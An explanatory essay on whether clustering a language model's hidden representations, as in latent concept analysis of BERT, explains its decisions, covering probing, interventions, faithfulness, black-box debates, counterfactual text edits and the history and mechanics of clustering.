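# Does clustering a language model's hidden representations explain its decisions?

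## Hidden representations and what it means to explain a decision

Latent concept analysis is a way of interpreting language models, the neural networks that classify, translate and write text. The network turns every word into a long list of numbers. Researchers collect these lists from thousands of sentences, group similar lists into clusters, and look for what the words in each cluster have in common. If a cluster holds names of football clubs, or adjectives of praise, they treat the shared property as a concept that the network has learned. Some also offer these concepts as explanations of the network's decisions. They hope to understand what people loosely call a black box. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, but the numbers don't come with meanings attached.

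Whether a cluster can explain a decision depends on what goes on between the text and the decision, so it helps to keep one decision in view. Take a one-line film review:

> The plot is thin, but the ending moved me.

A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative labels this one positive.

### From text to label

Suppose the model is BERT, which Jacob Devlin and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018) and which much of the clustering research studies. BERT splits the review into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It adds a classification token, which doesn't stand for any word, at the front. Each token then gets a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers that depends on the token and its position. In the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers, and twelve layers update all the vectors one after another. A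 token's vector at a given layer is its hidden representation there.

Vectors of two numbers are enough to show the ideas that matter here and, unlike vectors of 768 numbers, are easy to picture. The vector (3, 1) can be a point, three steps right and one step up from the origin, or a direction, the arrow from the origin to that point. Distance is the natural measurement for points, and clustering methods often use its square, which is the sum of the squared differences between matching coordinates. The squared distance between (3, 1) and (1, 2) is 2² + (−1)² = 5. The useful measurement for directions is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The dot product of the point (3, 1) with the direction (1, −1) is 3 − 1 = 2. It grows as the point lies further along the direction, is zero when the two are at right angles, and is negative when the point lies on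 the opposite side.

In a step called attention, a layer derives new vectors from each token and takes dot products between them to score how relevant every token is to every other. It scales the scores, turns them into weights that add up to one, and gives each token a mixture of the others' content in those proportions. A small network then transforms each token's vector separately. After a few layers, the vector for "moved" can also contain information about "ending" and "me". The same word therefore has different vectors in different sentences. *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings* (2020) gives the example of "handle", which can be a noun or a verb. Likewise, "moved" in the review should have a different vector from "moved" in "the family moved to Ohio".

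BERT's output layer predicts the label from a single vector, the final hidden representation of the classification token. This classification vector therefore has to contain everything the classifier needs from the whole text, as *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out. BERT is first trained to fill in hidden words and judge whether two sentences belong together. According to the BERT paper, the classification vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence at that stage. It becomes one through fine-tuning, in which developers add an output layer and continue training on labelled reviews, adjusting every number in the network. In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT this way on movie reviews, and it got 94.5% of the test labels right.

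The output layer is a linear classifier. It holds one weight vector per label, takes the dot product of each with the classification vector, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{s_+}}{e^{s_+}+e^{s_-}}$$

Suppose the review's classification vector is (3, 1), and the weights are (1, −1) for positive and (−1, 1) for negative. The scores are then 2 and −2, and the probability of "positive" is about 98%. The two scores are equal along the line where the coordinates are equal. This line is the decision boundary, which separates points labeled positive from points labeled negative. In 768 dimensions the boundary is still flat, which is what "linear" means.

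These toy numbers show a problem with using clusters to explain decisions. A second review at (7, 5) is far from the first, at a squared distance of 32, yet has the same scores. A third at (1, 2) is much closer, at a squared distance of 5, but falls on the negative side. The output layer responds only to where a vector lies relative to the boundary, whereas clustering responds to distance in every direction. In real models, distance may match the labels more closely, especially after fine-tuning has pushed the two labels apart, but this needs to be checked in each model.

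A decoder model, the kind behind chatbots, predicts the next token in a text. Each token can draw only on the tokens to its left, whereas in BERT it can draw on those on both sides. To classify the review, a user puts it in a prompt that ends with something like "This movie is" and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" as continuations. The last token's vector serves as the classification vector, and the output layer has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary instead of one for each label.

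### Encoded, used, computed

"Why did the model label this review positive?" can be a request for quite different things.

The question may be about what information the hidden representations hold. The vector for "moved" might encode that the word is a past-tense verb, that it concerns emotion rather than furniture, and that the review as a whole is favourable. A property is encoded in a vector if some outside procedure can recover it. The usual procedure is a probe, a small separate classifier trained to read the property off the vectors. Clustering is another, and *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings* treats a clustering as a stand-in for a set of probes. To show that a property is encoded, the probe or clusters must succeed on sentences that were not used to build them, and there must be some assurance that the success does not come from a shortcut. *Decodability is Not Causality*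 (2026) points to very accurate probes that turned out to exploit the format of the task.

A property can be encoded without making any difference to the answer. The past tense of "moved" is probably easy to recover and probably irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. Information counts as used only if changing it inside the model changes the output in the way the explanation predicts, so the evidence has to come from an intervention. BERT's architecture supplies a clean example. The output layer reads only the classification token's final vector, so the final-layer vector of "moved" can encode whatever it likes and the label will stay the same. (Its vectors in earlier layers are another matter, because attention can still pass their content on.)

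Experiments have also found a gap between what a probe can read from a vector and what affects the model's prediction, even where the architecture does not guarantee one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens that covered the objects, but patching those tokens (replacing their vectors with vectors from another image) no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions even though the probes recovered little. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a vector is unimportant. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several sciences talk about representation, distinguishes between information that is present, information that could be used, and information that is used. A successful linear probe shows that later layers could easily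 use the information, but not whether they do.

Explaining a decision also means identifying the steps that led to it. Suppose an intervention shows that the emotional sense of "moved" matters to the label. The network might copy that information straight to the classification token, gather it first at the full stop, or combine it with "but" to discount the complaint about the plot. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role because the same effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. They also cite evidence that later parts of a network can partly compensate when a researcher disables an earlier part, so the size of an effect reflects both the loss of that part and the compensation. To establish a step, they argue, researchers should state what operation the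 component performs and use it to predict where the effect should appear, which downstream quantities should change, and which should hardly change at all. To explain the whole computation, researchers would also need to show how the components depend on one another.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) addressed all three questions using film reviews in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, a study of small decoder models. In one of their methods, they sorted the vectors of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two clusters, without using labels, and took the direction from one cluster's centroid (its average) to the other's. In GPT-2 small, tokens from ordinary web text that lay far along this direction had the expected sentiment 78% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Clustering had therefore found a direction that encoded sentiment.

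To test whether the model uses the cluster direction, the researchers took pairs of real reviews with opposite sentiment and, in a somewhat larger model, swapped only the component along that direction. At the best layer, this flipped 14.8% of the answers, compared with 0.6% for a random direction and 53.5% for a direction the researchers had optimised to change the answer. On the artificial template reviews from which the adjectives came, the cluster direction flipped 72.7%. The direction does capture something the model uses, but apparently much less of it in real reviews than in template sentences.

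Finding the steps took a separate investigation. Tigges and colleagues traced a circuit of nine attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention in a layer) in GPT-2 small on the template reviews. Information about sentiment passes from the adjective and the verb to the neutral word "movie", and the last position then draws on all three words. Clusters alone don't show this path, because they group vectors without showing which vector fed into which.

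### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Suppose someone explains the label by saying that "moved" expresses strong feeling. Most people would accept this because they would judge the review the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The explanation about "moved" would be plausible but unfaithful if the network had actually relied on the word "but", perhaps because reviewers in the training data who concede a fault early tend to finish with praise.

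They worry about the practical consequences, and imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing explanation that is wrong about the model may be the worst possible outcome, worse than a clumsy explanation that nobody trusts.

They therefore argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions does not measure faithfulness either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the type of highlight would hint at whether the model was right, but none of the highlights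 would correctly explain the model's decision. This problem is especially relevant to cluster explanations, since researchers often use another language model to describe the clusters. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful.

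Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful an explanation method is for a given model, task and set of inputs, rather than require perfect faithfulness. An explanation simplifies the model's computation, so it will not match that computation for some inputs, and they think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. In their example, a method might work well enough for the sentiment of film reviews but fail at question answering.

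Explanations also differ in the range of inputs they cover. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as the label on this review. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, such as how it treats concessions before "but". Neither implies the other. The word "moved" may have decided this case but have no effect in "the studio moved the release date", and a tendency that holds across thousands of reviews may be absent from this one. Testing a local claim means intervening on the particular prediction, while testing a global claim requires results from a broad sample, preferably including reviews unlike those that suggested the pattern.

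### The clustering claim

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) first made the claim globally, about the model as a whole. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, they clustered BERT's hidden representations of words in news sentences and proposed that the clusters are latent concepts, the information that the model has learned about language. Two years later, Yu, Dalvi and colleagues applied the idea to single predictions with a method called LACOAT (latent concept attribution), which they describe as local. In their example, the word "trump" can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower, and they call these its facets. They argue that a model learns the facets in training and uses a particular one when it processes the word in a new sentence. They hypothesize that the cluster containing the word's vector shows which facet the model is using, and is therefore a correct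 explanation of the word and a richer one than the word alone.

For the film review, the method would group the vector of "moved" with those of training examples, perhaps "touched", "stirred" and "gripped", and offer the group as part of the reason for the label. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) makes the more careful claim that when the vector under study is the one that drives the prediction, such as the final classification vector, its concept "corresponds to the semantics underlying that prediction".

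The vector of "moved" lies close to those of "touched" and "stirred", which is evidence about what it encodes, and fairly good evidence if the cluster holds up on new sentences. But saying that the model reached "positive" using this facet is a claim about cause and effect, which closeness cannot establish. Yu and colleagues did intervene on the model in 2024, and found that subtracting a cluster's average vector changed up to 46% of predictions. However, they subtracted it from the classification vector, so the result applies much more directly to clusters that contain classification vectors than to the facet of a word like "moved".

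## What the black-box label covers and where it misleads

Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023) open *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* by calling language models black boxes, and give this as a reason to study how the models make decisions. They then cluster the hidden representations from each layer of BERT, two similar models and the larger Llama 2. To judge the clustering methods, they check whether at least 95% of the words in a cluster share a linguistic label, such as "past-tense verb". This is a sensible test of what the representations encode, but it doesn't examine how a model arrives at any particular output. The black-box label can also mislead, because researchers can record every number inside these models.

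The term "black box" comes from engineering. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described an engineer who receives a sealed box with terminals, applies whatever inputs he likes, and tries to work out the contents from the outputs. In 1963, the philosopher Mario Bunge published a general theory of black boxes, in which he related inputs to outputs and deliberately ignored what lay between them.

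Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found papers that called a model transparent if people could understand it and a black box if they could not. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. Only the secret function resembles the engineer's sealed box, whereas BERT is a black box because it is too complicated to comprehend.

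### Four different complaints

The simplest black-box problem to describe is a secret formula. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that approximated its predictions, found that this model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that this doesn't follow, because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to reproduce the predictions of a program that doesn't use it. Anyone with the formula could check directly whether race is among its inputs.

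People may also have the whole formula and still not understand it. This is the usual situation in clustering research.

People may understand a rule and still have no good reason to rely on it. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, they would have taken away the treatment that kept the risk low. The rule "asthma lowers the risk" is easy to understand, but the doctors also needed to know why it held and whether it would still hold once they acted on it.

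A person affected by a decision may have no way to contest it. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A defendant could challenge a wrong entry without understanding the formula if she could see her form and someone had the authority to correct it. Lipton argues that an explanation helps an appeal only if it makes claims that someone could show to be false and the decision can then change. In 2016 he found little published work on this. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that people who ask "why" want a contrast, such as why the bank refused this loan when it approved a similar one, and recommends interactive methods that make decisions easier to contest.

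Clustering is mainly relevant to the problem of understanding a model. It requires access to the model's internal numbers, so it can't help when the model is secret. It might help someone notice a suspicious rule, but it won't establish whether the rule is justified. If a model mislabeled a film review, a list of words such as "touched", "stirred" and "gripped" would give the reviewer little to dispute.

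### Reading every number in an open model

The smallest version of Llama 2 has about seven billion weights, the numbers that training adjusted, and anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download them. Each weight is used in roughly one multiplication per token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need more than two hundred years to process the first token of the film review.

Speed isn't the real obstacle to understanding a network. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, yet people can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. A computer could also log every multiplication behind the label "positive". But even with a complete and correct log, a reader couldn't tell which of the billions of steps mattered, whether "but" made the network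 discount the thin plot, or what would happen if the reviewer had written "although". Creel makes a similar point about image classifiers. Someone with the weights and the image can work out how every artificial neuron responds and still not know why the network classifies the image successfully, or how much each neuron contributed.

The two-number classifier from the previous section shows this on a small scale. Its weights for "positive" were (1, −1), so it subtracts the second coordinate of the classification vector from the first. That rule is clear, but it doesn't explain anything about film reviews until someone finds out what makes the first coordinate large, which depends on all the earlier layers. Clusters can supply part of the answer. If vectors with a large first coordinate mostly come from reviews that praise the acting, the subtraction starts to make sense, although the reader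 still has to learn how the earlier layers turned that praise into a large coordinate.

*Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable, warns against assuming that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. Specialists have the same difficulty. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two research teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, though both explanations had appeared valid.

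Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that people have "classically viewed" neural networks as black-box prediction machines. They prefer to see a network as containing representations and mechanisms that researchers can uncover, which leaves the problem of telling good explanations of these internals from bad ones. They set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks through their internal causes. The explanation must be about the model itself, refer to real things within it, make testable predictions, and trace a step-by-step causal chain to the behaviour.

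They apply these conditions to clustering, which they call a primitive form of explanation. Their version assigns a new input to a cluster and predicts that the model will treat it like a typical member. Researchers can test how often this prediction is correct, so it meets the condition about predictions. It fails the causal condition because belonging to a cluster is not a step in the model's computation. Clustering studies that also intervene on the model do provide causal evidence, but that evidence comes from the interventions.

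### What would count as transparent

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers claimed to make models interpretable without defining the word. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability "an ill-defined concept" and sorts models by the three kinds of transparency Lipton distinguished.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation from the input and weights in reasonable time, which clearly isn't possible with BERT. It is decomposable if every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. BERT doesn't fully meet this standard because most of its individual weights lack such a meaning, though most of its input tokens have one. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it can be proven to always reach the same solution. Researchers can prove this for linear models, but Lipton wrote that they could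 not guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem.

Lipton contrasts all three with post-hoc interpretation, which draws useful information from a finished model without necessarily revealing how it works. One of his examples resembles a cluster explanation. In 1999, Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a network's decision by listing the examples whose hidden representations were nearest to the new case, much as a doctor might cite similar patients. A cluster explanation puts such neighbours into a fixed group and names it. This is post-hoc by Lipton's classification, and he asks anyone who offers a post-hoc interpretation to state its purpose and show that the interpretation serves that purpose. He also warns that a method designed to satisfy people may produce misleading but plausible explanations.

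Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what someone knows about a computation. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm the system carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. She argues that people can have any one of these without the others, and takes many of her examples from science. Climate modellers add patches that have no principled justification but make a program work, and these can obscure or even alter its algorithm. Cosmologists found errors in standard software only when they compared the results of two packages. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a particular run, and reading the code would not reveal the corruption.

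A researcher with a copy of BERT can know nearly everything about a single run, because she can save the input review, every hidden representation and the final scores. She also knows the architecture and the training procedure. But she doesn't know the rule that the model learned in training. Creel calls this kind of knowledge functional transparency and says it is missing for deep networks. On this view, saved hidden representations are records of many runs, and clustering is an attempt to infer the learned rule from those records. Finding regularities in them is a reasonable start, but several rules could leave similar records, so someone has to test which one the model follows.

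In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) asks who needs to understand a system, and for what purpose. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the elements the person could cite to explain what the system does. The weights may be the right elements for one person but useless for another.

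Zednik's main example is a program that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant. The bank teller needs to know *what* the program does, including what to type in and what comes out. The applicant and the regulator want to know *why* it gives a certain score, which for Zednik means connecting the score to facts about the world, such as a low income or a foreign place of birth. The developer needs to know *how* the program gets from input to output to repair it. An engineer may also need to know *where* in the hardware a step takes place. Zednik draws these questions from David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science. He adds that to answer a "why" question, people often have to look outside the black box, at the environment in which the system learned and operates.

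Although transparency depends on the person and the question, whether that person has the answer is a matter of fact, not opinion. A film critic may be satisfied to hear that the model used an "emotional impact" concept and still be wrong about how it works. This is the gap between plausibility and faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

Zednik illustrates "how" questions with a study by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues of networks that evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out each bracket before combining the results, or it could keep a running total and flip the signs where needed. Both procedures end at −1, but just after reading the 3, a network using the first would hold −1 and one using the second would hold 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained probes on the hidden representations and found a better match with the running total. The study therefore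 gives evidence about which procedure a network follows even though both give the same answer. Zednik adds that it is unclear how anyone could use such probes to change a network's behaviour, which may limit how much the probes explain.

He also discusses variables inside a network that detect a feature. A good detector responds reliably when the feature is present, is the only variable that responds in that way, and significantly influences the output. A cluster that gathers "moved", "touched" and "stirred" across many new sentences would be evidence of a reliable response. It would not be evidence of influence on the output, and would probably be little evidence of uniqueness, since the same property may be readable from many tokens and layers.

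### Avoiding the box, or trusting it

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) lists four black-box problems: explaining a whole model, explaining a single outcome, inspecting a model, and designing a transparent one. Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions, researchers should focus on designing transparent models. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would replace the original, so any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user may not know which. Even near-perfect agreement would not be enough, because the two models could reach the same outputs from different information, as the COMPAS example shows.

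Her strongest evidence is that people often don't need the complicated model. A set of three if-then rules that used only a defendant's age and number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

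In these examples, though, the data scientists could build inputs that already meant something, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin makes her claim most firmly for such data, and says that interpretability is much harder to define for computer vision. Language raises similar difficulties. A linear model of film reviews could give each word in a 30,000-word vocabulary its own weight. Each weight would be readable, but nobody could consider them all at once. The word "thin" would also count against the film by the same amount whether or not "but" came after it. Lipton argues more generally that linear models often need elaborate, hand-built inputs to match deep networks, which makes those inputs hard to interpret. He also notes that a weight can change sign depending on the model's other inputs. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the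 model includes old age and immune problems.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong also applies only to a second model that has to reproduce the first one's behaviour. A partial explanation can be correct as long as nobody presents it as complete. For example, it is true that BERT's output layer takes only the final classification vector as input, although this leaves out nearly everything else about BERT. Cluster explanations could be correct partial explanations too, but they would need evidence that what they describe is part of the model's computation.

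Another response is that a good record of performance can be enough. The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm defended this view in *In Defense of the Black Box* (2019), arguing that opaque methods are worth using when they give the best results, or when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one. People already rely on experts whose brains they can't inspect. Refusing an opaque tool also has drawbacks. Creel reports that doctors distrust and avoid diagnostic systems that give no reasons, even when the systems reduce errors. Lipton warns that building transparent models to win doctors' trust might get in the way of better health care.

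For sorting film reviews, this seems right as a policy, since a wrong label does little harm. The main reply is that a performance record only covers the conditions it was collected under. The pneumonia model predicted deaths correctly, but would have stopped doing so once doctors acted on its predictions. Creel adds that scientists often have no independent way to check a computer's result, so they need to see the process to catch errors. Even where performance is enough to judge whether to use a model, it doesn't show how the model decides.

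### Explaining behaviour by editing the text

Researchers can also change only the model's input. If replacing "the ending moved me" with "the ending bored me" turns the label negative, the opinion of the ending affected this prediction. This test shows cause and effect in terms that people care about, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret a hidden representation. It also works on a model whose internals are secret, as long as the owner lets people submit texts.

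It is hard to change one concept in a text and nothing else. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers rewrite 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews to make the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or absent while keeping everything else the same. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five people judged each text, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the chosen aspect had the intended value.

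One of their simplified examples is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To make the food negative, the editor writes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter." If *N* is the model's output for a text, the effect of the change is

$$\text{effect} = N(x_{\text{edited}}) - N(x_{\text{original}})$$

Suppose the model assigns one to five stars the probabilities (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1) for the original review and (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0) for the edited one. Subtracting the first from the second gives the effect of the edit, (0.1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.1), which mainly moves probability from four stars to two. Averaging such effects over many pairs shows how the model responds to a concept in general.

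Abraham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to predict the star rating and compared its average responses with those of human raters. These are the changes in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive:

| Aspect | Human ratings | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT ranked the aspects in the same order as people did, but it was more sensitive than they were to service and ambiance. This useful finding did not require looking inside the model.

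The researchers then used the edits to test methods that claim to estimate a concept's effect without them. For each pair, they measured the distance between the effect that a method predicted and the one they had observed, and averaged the distances:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \text{Dist}\big(N(x') - N(x),\ \text{predicted effect}\big)$$

Here *D* is the set of pairs, and *x* and *x′* are the texts before and after the change. One version of the distance compares only the direction of the two effects, another compares only their size, and a third compares both.

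A simple baseline did best. To estimate how the model's output would change if the lobster were terrible, it finds a different customer's review with the same combination of opinions as the edited text, and subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for this one. Most of the more sophisticated methods did worse. One of them, TCAV, finds a direction for a concept among the hidden representations and calculates how sensitive the output is to a small step along it. Another, INLP, removes a concept from the representations, and it tied for best at predicting the direction of the effect.

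The comparison was not quite even, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. The baseline was given the change the editor was making and predicted labels for the other aspects, while TCAV was given neither. The result shows that a method can use a model's internals and still do worse than one that only compares outputs, but because of this difference in information, it doesn't show that directions in hidden representations are useless. None of the methods used clusters of the kind Dalvi and colleagues call latent concepts, but researchers could test a cluster explanation the same way if it predicted how the output should change.

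Many of the edits were extensive rewrites, so a difference in output may partly reflect length or phrasing, even if readers agree that only one opinion changed. More importantly for explaining a decision, the effects of the edits don't reveal the steps inside the model. One network might score the food and the service separately and add the results, while another blends them into an overall impression early on, and both could respond identically to every edit in the collection. In the template reviews that Tigges and colleagues studied, swapping the adjective would show that the adjective matters, but not that the information passes through the neutral word "movie" on its way to the answer.

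CEBaB also covers only the four concepts that its designers chose. Clustering could suggest edits that nobody had planned. If BERT's representations of "moved", "touched" and "stirred" cluster together, a researcher can write pairs of reviews that differ only in whether the film affected the reviewer emotionally, and see whether BERT's label changes. The result would be informative about the model even if the cluster turned out to be an artifact of the clustering method.

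## How hidden vectors are clustered and named

Researchers clustered hidden representations more than three decades before anyone tried it on BERT. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) described NETtalk, a small network that learned to read English aloud. It took a window of seven letters and produced the sound of the middle one. It had 80 hidden units between input and output, so each letter in its context had a hidden representation of 80 numbers.

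Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged these vectors for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, and clustered the averages. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Vowel pairings tended to group by letter, while consonant pairings grouped more by how similar they sounded. They then repeated the analysis on three networks that had started training from different random weights. The final weights had nothing in common, but the clusters formed the same hierarchy apart from some details. This is still one of the better arguments for clustering, because the pattern of which vectors lie close together stays much the same from one training run to the next, even though the individual numbers in a vector may change.

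Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, used the same technique on words. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29, such as "woman smash plate", and trained a network to predict each next word. The network was recurrent, meaning it took in its previous hidden state along with the current word. The input codes for any two words were equally different, so they contained no information that "cat" is more like "dog" than like "smash". After training, Elman saved all 27,354 hidden vectors, averaged them for each word, and clustered the 29 averages. The tree divided verbs from nouns, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans from animals. When he replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", and ran the sentences through the network without further training, "zog" appeared in the same place in the tree as "man" had.

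Elman added the labels "nouns" and "animates" to the tree himself. He pointed out that the network had information only about the order of words, not about the world. What he called animate nouns were, in the network's data, just words that appear in similar contexts. In a footnote he relayed Tony Plate's warning that the averaging could produce such groups even without learning. A hidden vector in this network depends heavily on the preceding words, and nouns of one kind follow similar words, so their averages will be similar whatever the network has learned. Elman therefore recommended checking the result by clustering individual occurrences. *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988) clustered the hidden states of a network of this type trained on strings from a small artificial grammar. The states encoded information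 about the whole path through the grammar, so a cluster may reflect much more than the current word.

### From news sentences to a thousand clusters

Dalvi and colleagues clustered individual occurrences of words, as Elman had advised. They took 250,000 random sentences, about five million words, from a collection of 2018 news. They then removed words that appeared only once or more than ten times, as well as closed-class words, the small, fixed set of grammatical words such as "the" and "but". This left about 210,000 occurrences.

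This filter limits what the clusters can later explain. In the film review, "but" marks which of the two opinions carries more weight, yet it could never appear in one of these clusters. "Moved" would probably be missing too, because the filter drops words that occur more than ten times, and "moved" almost certainly does in five million words of news. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) uses the same number of sentences from the same collection but describes the filter differently. Under that description, "moved" would stay in, because the filter drops words that appear *fewer* than ten times and keeps at most ten occurrences of each remaining word.

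Dalvi and colleagues ran the sentences through BERT and saved the vector of every remaining word at every layer. If BERT had split a word into pieces, they averaged the vectors of the pieces. They then clustered each layer separately with agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which starts with every vector in a cluster of its own and keeps merging two clusters at a time. To decide which two, they used Ward's criterion, which picks the merge with the lowest cost:

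$$\text{cost}(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\;\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

Here |*A*| is the number of vectors in cluster *A* and *μ* is a cluster's centroid. The cost is how much the merge increases the total squared distance between the vectors and their clusters' centroids.

Four points on a line, at 0, 1, 5 and 7, illustrate the procedure. At each step, the algorithm chooses the merge that least increases the total squared distance from points to their cluster centroids. Merging 0 and 1 adds ½ × 1² = 0.5, merging 5 and 7 adds ½ × 2² = 2, and merging 1 and 5 adds ½ × 4² = 8. The algorithm therefore merges 0 and 1 first, giving a cluster with its centroid at 0.5. Merging 5 into this cluster would add ⅔ × 4.5² = 13.5, so the algorithm instead merges 5 and 7, which adds 2 and gives a centroid at 6. The last merge joins the two pairs and adds (2 × 2)/(2 + 2) × 5.5² = 30.25.

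The fraction in the formula makes merges between large clusters less likely. The formula gives *d*²/2 for merging two single vectors at a distance *d*, but 50*d*² for merging two clusters of 100 vectors whose centroids are the same distance apart.

In the toy example, the jump from 2 to 30.25 is a good reason to stop at two clusters. BERT's vectors gave no such clear stopping point. Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard methods for choosing the number of clusters, *K*, and found the results unreliable. They chose *K* = 1,000, which avoided having many clusters with over a thousand occurrences or many with fewer than five different words. Getting from 210,000 clusters to 1,000 takes 209,000 merges and leaves an average of 210 occurrences in each cluster. The merges also form a tree, so a cluster can have a sibling, the cluster it would have joined next.

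### Naming the clusters

At this point a cluster is only a list of words with their sentences. To turn the lists into concepts, Dalvi and colleagues asked people to annotate them. Because annotation is expensive, they used only a random 279 of the final layer's 1,000 clusters. Three annotators saw each cluster as a word cloud, with more frequent words in larger type, and could look up the sentences the words came from. They judged whether the cluster was meaningful and, if so, named it. When the cluster had a sibling, they also judged whether the two together would make a meaningful group. A further step settled disagreements.

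In the final judgments, 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1%) were meaningful, and 142 of the 187 sibling pairs also made sense as a single group. Agreement on the question about single clusters, measured with Fleiss's kappa, was 0.61, where 0 means people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. The raw agreement was much higher, at about 92%, but two people who each answered "yes" at random 87% of the time would agree on about 77% of clusters. The 0.61 is probably a little too high, because it was calculated by comparing each annotator with the settled answer, which the annotators' own votes had helped to determine.

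To count as meaningful, a cluster only needed words that were similar in meaning, grammar or spelling, so a group of hyphenated words counted as much as a group of German towns. This broad definition is reasonable for a survey of what BERT's vectors encode, but we can't tell from the 87.1% how many clusters are about things that would matter to a decision.

The annotators produced 174 different labels, 152 of which concern meaning. Each label goes from general to specific, as in "entertainment: sport: ice hockey", and a cluster can have several labels. For example, a cluster of German footballers' first names, all at the start of a sentence, would get labels for the country, the sport, the type of name and the position in the sentence.

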